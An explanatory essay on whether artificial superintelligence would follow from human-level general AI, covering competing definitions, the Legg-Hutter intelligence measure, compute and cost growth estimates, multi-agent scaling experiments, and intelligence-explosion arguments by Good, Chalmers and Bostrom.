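# Would artificial superintelligence follow from general AI? The case for, and the views that it is unlikely or would not be recognised

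## What general AI and superintelligence mean, and what it is for one to lead to the other

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Several AI companies have said they intend to build AGI. Researchers disagree about whether ASI would follow if they succeeded.

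Many expect general AI to lead to superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that people who can build a machine equal to a human mind can then extend it, particularly if the machine helps with the design work. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. But they write that nobody can reliably forecast how fast progress would go or where it would end.

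The doubters have different reasons. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the runaway growth that many scenarios assume. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology"; on their view, AGI might change the world about as much as the internet did. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, has proposed that AI trained on human work cannot form basic concepts that humans lack. Other critics hold that "human-level" and "superintelligent" are too poorly defined for the question to have an answer.

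### What counts as AGI

The vocabulary for advanced AI systems is unsettled. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists 101 definitions across 69 terms. People commonly use "AGI" for a system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, according to *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, a short survey by the AI evaluation group METR.

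Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to organise these definitions. It separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many tasks it does that well), and grades performance by comparison with people.

| Level | Performance | Narrow system at this level |
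|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

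Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a "Competent AGI" may be Expert or Superhuman at some of them. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. They call a general system at the Superhuman level ASI.

"Competent AGI" is close to the ordinary meaning of AGI but sets a somewhat higher standard, because the percentiles refer only to adults who already have the skill in question. The median programmer, for example, is much better at programming than the typical person, who cannot program at all.

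The scheme also doesn't specify what share of tasks counts as "most tasks". Morris and colleagues expected the share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, and they declined to name a figure. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general, with nothing in between, and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

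Other definitions of AGI start much higher. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues matched to their Exceptional level. METR uses the term only for AI that does nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on projects that take months. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition under which AGI is reached when an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. That last definition already includes most of what ASI means, so the step from AGI to ASI is small or absent, and the claim that ASI follows is close to true by definition. The claim is substantive only if AGI means something near the level of an ordinary person.

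### Better than any expert, or better than a whole field

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularised the term, defined a superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The definition leaves open which humans it is being compared with, and whether they work alone.

Morris and colleagues compare an AI system with individual people. A general system would reach their top level if it were slightly better than the best living mathematician at mathematics, slightly better than the best living lawyer at law, and so on across most tasks. A large research institute might still outperform it.

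Genewein and colleagues compare artificial superintelligence (ASI) with organisations. They ask for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that works at least ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, that means doing 200,000 years of human labour in about one year. The imaginary experts have only the technology and books of 2010, because with up-to-date tools and enough time they could first build an ASI and let it solve the problem, and then no machine would ever count as better than people.

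They considered a still higher bar, under which a system is superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. They rejected it, partly because the bar would keep rising as people used AI to extend their own abilities. They also acknowledged an intermediate case, a system that performs at expert level in every field but no better. Such a system would have expertise in more fields than any person ever has, and they accepted that this could also be called a form of superintelligence.

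A phrase such as "matching or exceeding humans in most domains" can describe systems at either of these bars, though the bars are far apart. A system would be an AGI if it drafted contracts as well as the median lawyer, wrote code as well as the median programmer, and did as well in the other professions. Another system would meet the DeepMind bar for ASI if it completed in one year a drug-discovery programme that would take a large pharmaceutical company ten, and did the equivalent in every other industry. If a forecast or argument uses the phrase without specifying which humans are being compared, it may be about either system, and good reasons to expect the first are not in themselves reasons to expect the second.

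### A formula for general intelligence

Another way to define the upper end is to leave people out of the definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did so in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Both are also authors of the DeepMind report, and Legg is an author of the 2023 levels, so a good deal of the vocabulary of this debate comes from one small circle. After going through some 70 earlier definitions, they settled on the idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a number, the Legg-Hutter score:

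Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule that takes the history so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess.
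- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate. An environment outside this set could not serve as a test, and most such environments have too little structure for an agent to learn anything.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
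- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's score.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The cap on rewards keeps their total finite without a discount rate. Discounting later rewards is the usual method, but any fixed rate limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan, and some tasks will always need a longer view.

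A small calculation shows how the score rewards breadth. Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complicated environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. An agent that earns half the reward in all three scores about 0.079, roughly eighty times as much. For the same reason, Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score, as Legg and Hutter told the magazine The World of Intelligence (2005). If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a strong player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

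The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter described in 2000. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, then picks the action with the highest expected reward over the long run. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because an action likely to reveal something useful already has a higher expected reward.

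AIXI would have to evaluate infinitely many programs, so no computer can run it, and no computer can calculate the score exactly either. Programs can approximate AIXI from below, and with suitable methods they get closer as they receive more computing power. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the resulting continuum as running from the simplest reactive agents to universally optimal ones, and human ability falls somewhere in between.

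The score depends on the idealised general-purpose computer used to measure program length, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that this makes it "entirely subjective". An average over all computable worlds is also a poor guide to success in this one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, because other agents start with far more knowledge about Earth.

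The formula therefore supports only the conclusion that "more generally intelligent than a human" can have a definite meaning, at least once a reference computer is chosen, and that the definition sets no ceiling at the human level. Some critics reject any single scale of intelligence, including this one. The formula also doesn't provide an estimate of how much computation a higher score requires. Brute-force ways of approximating AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal gain in score, so even though the scale extends well beyond the human level, machines could stop a little above it because the next step requires too much computation.

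### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about superintelligence often slide between four statements:

- ASI is possible.
- ASI would follow from AGI.
- It would follow quickly.
- People would recognise it when it came.

The possibility of ASI is the easiest of these to defend. AlphaFold already predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists can, and chess programs have long beaten the best human players. Skill beyond the human range therefore exists in single domains, and no known physical law forbids it in many domains at once. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any ASI, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. These limits rule out omnipotence, but they have little bearing on particular abilities. For example, an ASI could not play provably perfect chess, because the tree of possible games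 is too large to search, but existing programs play far better than any human without searching the whole tree.

The claim that ASI would follow from AGI is stronger than the claim that ASI is possible. No law of physics forbids landing people on Mars, but that did not follow from the Moon landing in 1969. Here, "follow" means that the work that produced AGI, or the AGI systems themselves, would go on to produce ASI. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways this might happen. Developers could continue to scale up existing methods, or discover new ones. Large numbers of AGI systems could form collectives that are much more capable than their members. AI could also take over part or all of AI research and so improve its own successors. These routes can run in parallel, and the claim requires only that one of them, or some combination, lead to ASI.

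The claim that ASI would follow from AGI usually leaves two conditions unstated: a time limit and whether people choose to continue development. "Would follow within ten years" is a much stronger claim than "would follow eventually", which says little more than that ASI is possible and people will keep trying. Governments or companies might also decide to stop at AGI, and Genewein and colleagues include deliberate slowdown among the things that could hold progress back. Someone who expects a successful ban and someone who expects the technology to stall both predict that ASI will not follow, but they disagree about what the technology can do. Most of the dispute is about what would happen if development continued.

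How quickly ASI would follow is also a separate question. The fastest scenarios involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each round of progress comes faster than the one before. Thorstad's criticism of sustained runaway growth applies most directly to these scenarios. Someone could accept all of it and still expect ASI after several decades of ordinary research.

Genewein and colleagues say that people given an ASI would certainly not recognise it if they gave it only mundane tasks. Their own definition of ASI is of little practical help, because applying it directly would require thousands of experts to work for years on each test problem.

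### Jagged ability and the first AGI

AI's ability is jagged, which means that it is far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. AI has not passed the typical person in every subject at about the same time, although the levels in the table might suggest that it would.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed measuring this by subtracting the human average from a model's result on a task and dividing by the standard deviation of the human results. Their example uses two Google models that were recent in January 2026. On AIME, a mathematics contest with 15 problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41 percent against a human average of 64.2 percent, which is 1.02 standard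 deviations below. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, rose to 2.29 standard deviations above the human average on AIME and 0.47 above it on ARC-AGI-1.

The successor's profile is smoother because the weak subject improved more than the strong one. But two tasks are very little evidence, and part of the smoothing may come from the test's maximum score, since the mathematics score had almost no room left to rise.

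Newer systems are more capable but show the same unevenness. According to Genewein and colleagues, by November 2026 AI had proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. It had also translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But Genewein and colleagues also list clear weaknesses in continual learning (picking up new knowledge and skills after training, as any new employee does), very long tasks and robust planning.

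Morris and colleagues treat a system's level of general intelligence as the floor of its abilities, with individual strengths rising above it. A system becomes an AGI when the floor reaches the human level. By then its greatest strengths will be far above the human level, unless their lead over the floor shrinks in the meantime. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start.

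Jaggedness therefore puts AGI closer to ASI than the two definitions suggest, since an AGI would already be partway there on many tasks. How much closer depends on the standard set for ASI, because a system could outperform every individual mathematician without outperforming a research field of tens of thousands. ASI must also excel in virtually all domains, so one persistent weakness could delay it for years. Morris and colleagues think that jaggedness will probably last, but they concede that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to correct its own deficits, in which case the remaining gaps could close at about the same time.

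### Where the doubts differ

Sceptical views fall into three kinds, and evidence that counts against one may leave the others untouched.

Some sceptics accept that ASI is a meaningful concept, and perhaps that it is possible, but expect an obstacle to stop progress between AGI and ASI. Possible obstacles include the rising cost of computing power, a shortage of training data and the tendency of research to get harder as a field matures. Another is Lerchner's hypothesis, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They note that even if the hypothesis were true, it might limit only individual systems, and a large collective of them could still meet their bar for ASI. These are empirical predictions, which trends in AI research can support or weaken.

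Other sceptics think the concept is confused. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition for two reasons. People differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that "human" is not a fixed standard. Humans are also not general problem-solvers in any formal sense, because their skills are adapted to a narrow range of tasks. If that is right, no measurement could show that a machine had reached the human level, and it is a mistake to ask what comes after it.

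The objection applies more strongly to AGI than to ASI. Whether a jagged system is "about as capable as a typical person" depends on which person is chosen and how the system's strengths are weighed against its weaknesses. A system that outperformed every person and every organisation at every task would be more capable under any choice of person or weighting. But if it outperformed them at only nearly every task, someone would still have to decide which of its remaining failures matter.

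The remaining sceptics think that people would not recognise advanced AI. Its abilities might take a form that people do not count as intelligence, or might lie beyond any test that people know how to set. This view is compatible with progress that never slows down, and it conflicts with the expectation that progress will stop short. But test scores that have stopped rising would fit both views, so the two can be hard to tell apart. Separating them would take other evidence, such as whether the systems kept solving problems that had defeated everyone else.

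## The case from scale: faster, cheaper and more numerous copies

The simplest argument that ASI would follow from AGI does not need any AI system to become smarter than a person, or to help design its successors. It has four premises:

- Human ability is not a natural ceiling for machines.
- Developers can speed up a digital system, copy it along with everything it has learned, and pass on what one copy learns to the others.
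- The computing power available for AI keeps growing, and any given AI task keeps getting cheaper.
- Large, well-organised groups can do things that none of their members could do alone.

If all four premises hold, AI that never exceeds the level of an individual person could still outperform any human organisation, because so many copies would be working so fast. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would not amount to ASI. They think the main question may be whether the growth can last long enough. But the fourth premise is the weakest, and they treat it as an open research question.

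### Advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which increase with computing power:

- Digital systems take in and produce information faster. A language model can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster on faster hardware, or follow many lines of thought at once on more of it.
- They can hold more in memory. Current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
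- They can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running.
- Operators can copy them exactly, including their memories, and can start, pause and restore copies as needed.
- Copies can learn from each other's recorded experience. If they are copies of the same model, they can even share the numerical adjustments that learning makes to it.

Exact copying matters most for the argument from scale. A human chemist takes many years to train, and each new one takes just as long. Developers would need to train an AI chemist only once, and could then run as many copies as their hardware allowed.

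Brains may have some advantages over machines. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can exchange so little information with it, and that machines without this bottleneck may never need to form such models. AI systems trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether this solves the problem.

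Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter. More hardware and more copies lead directly to the speed and collective forms. They lead to the quality form only if a large group of ordinary minds can have ideas that no ordinary mind would have alone. Bostrom argued that any of the three could eventually build the other two, but this relies on AI doing AI research, which the argument from scale is meant not to assume.

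### How fast effective compute is growing

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a certain level of ability, effective compute has doubled, even if nobody has bought a single chip. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly rates:

1.5 (chip performance per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) = 11.25

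They round this down to tenfold growth a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so for every copy of an AI system that can run today, 10 billion could run then, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

The newest figures broadly support the hardware part of this estimate, with one correction. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year, almost exactly the first factor. It also shows the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing by 2.5 times a year, but that figure already includes the improvement in the chips. Spending on chips must therefore have grown by only about 1.7 times a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49).

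With threefold gains from algorithms, this would make effective compute grow about 7.5 times a year across the industry. The rate would be 9 times a year based on the world's stock of AI computing power, which tripled in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. It would be 15 times a year based on the computation used in the largest training runs, which has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Tenfold a year is a fair round estimate for the present.

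Ten more years at that rate is much less plausible. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year increases about 9,500-fold in a decade. Anthropic alone was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A 9,500-fold increase would bring that to about $380 trillion a year, about three times the current output of the world economy.

The contribution of algorithms is the most uncertain of the three factors. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Multiplying that range by Epoch's figure for computing power, 2.5 times a year, would give growth in effective compute of 5 to 125 times a year.

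Multiplying the three factors also assumes that they are independent, which they may not be. An earlier study estimated that algorithms made pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the period's key innovations on small models and surveyed the evidence on others, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

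Much of the rest appears only in large training runs. In their comparison, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If this pattern is general, slower growth in hardware would also slow the measured progress in algorithms.

Better data also accounts for part of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and the newer methods 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

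### What a fixed amount of AI work would cost

The number of copies that people can afford depends on the cost of running a system, not on the cost of training it. For this calculation, Genewein and colleagues leave out investment altogether. Cheaper hardware (1.5 times a year) and more efficient running of models (3 times a year) would together cut the cost of a fixed workload by a factor of 4.5 a year, which they round down to 4. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then become cheap within a decade:

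| Years from now | Total reduction in cost | Cost of the workload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | $1 billion |
| 6 | 4,096-fold | $244,000 |
| 8 | 65,536-fold | $15,000 |
| 10 | 1,048,576-fold | $954 |

By the same arithmetic, a very large AGI workforce would become affordable soon after the first expensive system. Suppose one AGI initially costs $1 million a year to run. A million copies would cost $1 trillion a year, which no company could pay, but six years later they would cost $244 million a year.

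The prices companies charge for a given level of performance on standard tests have fallen faster than fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies, one finding that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year since 2023, and the other finding an average factor of 13. Some of the drop comes from price competition, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

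The calculation covers only work that current systems can already do. More advanced systems may need much more computation, and in competitive fields such as cyber defence, users may have to buy the most advanced system available. Developers may also use much of the new computing power for research. All of these would reduce the number of copies. But if costs fall fourfold each year, even a first AGI that cost 100 times as much to run as expected would delay reaching the predicted number of copies by only a little over three years.

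### Why computing power alone is not enough

Running more copies is only one way to use more computing power. Each of the four routes from AGI to ASI has its own main uncertainty, and progress on one may speed up the others.

| Route | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Scaling up computing power, models and data | How much ability each increase in scale will add |
| New paradigms, such as a different kind of architecture or training | Whether and when researchers will discover them |
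| Collectives of AGI systems | How abilities emerge when many agents interact |
| AI that improves AI | Whether progress would accelerate or soon fade |

Scaling is the only one of these routes with a long enough record to extrapolate. As developers have increased computing power, data and model size, prediction error has often fallen along an approximate power law, so each doubling of scale reduces the error by about the same percentage. If scale grows at a steady rate, the absolute improvement gets a little smaller each year.

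Recent results from OpenAI have been better than that. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the prediction error of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. This is strong evidence against the idea that pretraining has stalled. But it comes from one company and one kind of text, and no known formula converts a lower prediction error into a level of general ability.

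Enough computing power could in theory produce superintelligence by brute force, because learning is a search for a model that fits the data and planning is a search for actions that work. In practice, the number of possibilities grows too quickly. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead by exhaustive search takes about 35 times as much computation. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, a program that relies on exhaustive search would gain one extra move about every 18 months.

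Searching for the best AI model in this way is even more hopeless. A model with 10 trillion internal numbers, each a 0 or a 1, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell calculates that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all.

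Successful programs therefore depend on good priors, which are assumptions about where the answer is likely to be. A strong chess program accurately estimates which positions are promising and ignores almost all the others. Language models learn their priors from enormous amounts of text. But a system may never find answers that its priors rate as unlikely, even with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that scaling any particular kind of system will eventually bring diminishing returns, and that further progress will then require new ideas.

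A developer can also spend more computation after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try many answers to the same question. Genewein and colleagues judge that today's models stop improving fairly quickly with this method, and that it could not turn an AGI into an ASI. The plateau can still be high. They describe expensive AI runs that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But if longer thinking stops helping, the remaining way to use more computing power without a new idea is to run more copies.

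### Physical and logical limits

Physics and mathematics set some limits that scaling cannot remove. These include the speed of light, the minimum energy for erasing a bit (Landauer's principle), and limits on how fast a given amount of matter can compute and how much information a region of space can hold.

Brains are far from some of these limits. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for each operation, but does not limit how much energy a system can use in total. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, which is 50 million times as much.

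The logical limits apply to people as well as machines, so they don't stop a machine from doing better than a person. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. According to complexity theory, some problems probably require impractical amounts of computation in the worst case, although good approximate answers often take much less.

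The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees with part of this, proposing that conscious understanding may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. Human thought might then be free of some limits that machines have. Most researchers assume the opposite. Even if Penrose were right, this would mainly be a reason to doubt that AGI is possible, and would have little bearing on what happens once it exists.

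The pace of the physical world is a more serious limit. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly its designers think. The DeepMind definition of ASI requires work at least ten times faster than that of human experts. If waiting for experiments takes up more than a tenth of a project's time, faster thinking alone cannot achieve this, and the AI would also have to manage with fewer experiments or run more of them at once. An AI might therefore miss the speed requirement in some fields of medicine and biology while easily meeting it in mathematics or software.

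### A superintelligence or a large workforce?

Measured in hours of labour, AGI copies would easily reach the DeepMind bar of 200,000 years of human work in about one year. A million copies working at human speed would do a million years of work in that time. But the bar refers to the work of experts, and a system need only match a typical person to count as AGI. No number of typical people could replace a physics department. The first AGI's uneven abilities would help, and developers could train some copies as specialists.

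Whether a large workforce of AI agents would be superhuman probably depends on the task. Looking for faults in software is easy to divide, because thousands of agents can examine different files and a test can confirm what they find. A large workforce could be superhuman at such work even if no single agent were brilliant. A proof that depends on one unexpected idea is much harder to divide. Genewein and colleagues think the main question may be how many kinds of problem large groups can handle, and whether these include most research and development.

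Copies would have advantages as colleagues. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. New copies start with the same knowledge as the old ones and can read each other's code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to make it much easier to use many researchers at once, though he argues that there will always be a limit to how many can be useful. Agents could also organise themselves through markets, without central management.

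Long projects are also difficult because a small risk of error at each step accumulates. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026), two Alibaba researchers' response to the DeepMind report, gives the example of an agent that buys goods in six steps, from finding a supplier to checking the delivery. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only 53 percent of the time. Ding and Wang attribute these failures to unreliable websites and outdated information, which more computing power would not fix.

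The calculation assumes the agent gets one attempt at each step. If it could detect every failure and try once more, with the same chance of success, each step would succeed 99 percent of the time and the whole purchase 94 percent. Extra copies can therefore help a great deal where mistakes are easy to notice and undo, but much less when a mistake stays hidden until the end.

### Experiments with groups of agents

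In experiments so far, adding agents has often helped at first and then stopped helping. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) covers several studies in which performance peaked at three or four agents, or barely improved after five. In one study, accuracy dropped significantly between five and ten agents. Simple voting did better, with steady but modest gains up to 40 agents. A system that coordinated more than a thousand agents kept improving, but only logarithmically, so each doubling added about the same small amount.

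*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in groups whose agents all used the same language model. Performance typically rose to a peak and then fell as agents were added, while the amount of text they had to process grew with the square of their number. In abstract algebra and formal logic, there was no initial rise. With the model Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy dropped by 27 percent between one agent and eight, as redundant and conflicting arguments disrupted the reasoning.

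In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), teams of agents with a memory of earlier tasks improved with experience, and larger teams generally did better. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a team of five overtook a team of seven after about the fifth task.

One reason for the diminishing returns is that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they always vote the same way, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time, the same as a single agent.

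Most groups fall somewhere in between. When n estimates all have the same correlation ρ with each other, a standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent estimates they are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred agents are worth about nine independent ones and a million are worth about ten, which is the limit for any number of copies.

Two recent papers apply this kind of reasoning to language models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) derives upper bounds, which depend on the agents' diversity, on how much information a group can contribute. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is named after the finding that people pull a rope less hard in a group than alone. It proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a group provide independent evidence. In some cases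 this number keeps rising as the group grows, and in others it has a fixed upper limit.

These results count against the idea that a million copies would automatically be superintelligent, but they are weak evidence about what AGI copies could do. Most of the experiments had a handful of agents, all well short of AGI, answer the same question together. A company divides its work instead, and two agents that repair different parts of a program can both be useful even if they think identically. Shared blind spots would still be a problem when the agents check each other's repairs. Trammell suggests a more relevant experiment, in which increasingly large groups of agents work for a fixed time on a real research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently.

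Developers may also be able to make copies less alike. Trammell notes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI teams are currently much less diverse than human ones, but he expects further training to reverse this eventually, because a neural network is much easier to change than a brain. In the voting example, reducing the correlation from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the ceiling from ten independent agents to a hundred.

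## The case from AI that improves AI

Developers could also put their AGI systems to work on AI research, so that each improvement in AI would also improve the systems doing the research. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

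Good's argument starts from a machine already far beyond the human level, so it does not show that AGI would lead to such a machine.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, added the earlier steps. His argument has three premises:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as the average person.
- If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
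- If there is, there will soon be AI far above the human level, for example as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

Chalmers makes all his comparisons with individuals, not organisations, and does not count faster thinking as greater intelligence. By "soon" he means within decades. He thought "within years" was also a reasonable guess, but chose the more cautious figure.

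Each premise also includes the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers kept the definition this narrow because the argument would be almost trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence. If AI research became too hard, for instance, that would not count as a defeater, and the argument would have failed.

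The first premise is the arrival of AGI. Chalmers supports the second by arguing that people will probably create AGI by a method they can extend. Programmers can improve almost any program, and developers who reach the human level through machine learning can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Some methods are harder to extend. A perfect simulation of a human brain, for example, would not become more intelligent if the simulation became more accurate. But Chalmers expected simulated brains to help researchers find a method they could extend.

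An opponent could reply that human intelligence is at or near the maximum, or that people happen to be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers found both ideas implausible, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit. It is harder to dismiss the more modest doubt that developers who can improve their method may not be able to improve it enough to get from the intelligence of an average person to beyond that of the most intelligent one, as the premise requires.

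### The proportionality thesis

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a system 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, the thesis implies that this system can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such steps, the resulting system would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

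If the gains shrink, however, the total improvement may be limited. If the first step adds 10 percent, the next 5 percent and the one after that 2.5 percent, and the gains keep halving, the total gain will never exceed about 21 percent. Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not much better designers.

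He replied that small differences in ability can have large effects. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than the average person, but he helped to design the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. The example suggests that talent matters a great deal in research, but gives little evidence on whether each new generation of AI would find the next improvement as easy as the last. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind such arguments lack support.

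The thesis need only hold for one kind of AI, and for enough steps to reach superintelligence. It also requires a scale on which "10 percent more intelligent" is meaningful. If a system's score rises from 100 to 110 and then to 121, it has gained 10 percent each time. On a logarithmic scale, the same two gains would add equal amounts, so the percentage increase would fall. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit ordinary judgements about intelligence.

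He also offers a version that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. This version does not need a single scale of intelligence, but it depends crucially on the link between the two abilities. AI systems might become extraordinarily good at training AI but remain poor at medicine, in which case they would fall short of ASI.

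### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's 2014 book expresses the same idea as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort, but as the system improves, it can supply more itself.

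Suppose an AI system does all the research on itself, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, and suppose its intelligence first doubles in 12 months. If recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement) stays constant, every later doubling will also take 12 months. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the next two doublings will take 24 and 48 months. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling will be quicker than the one before.

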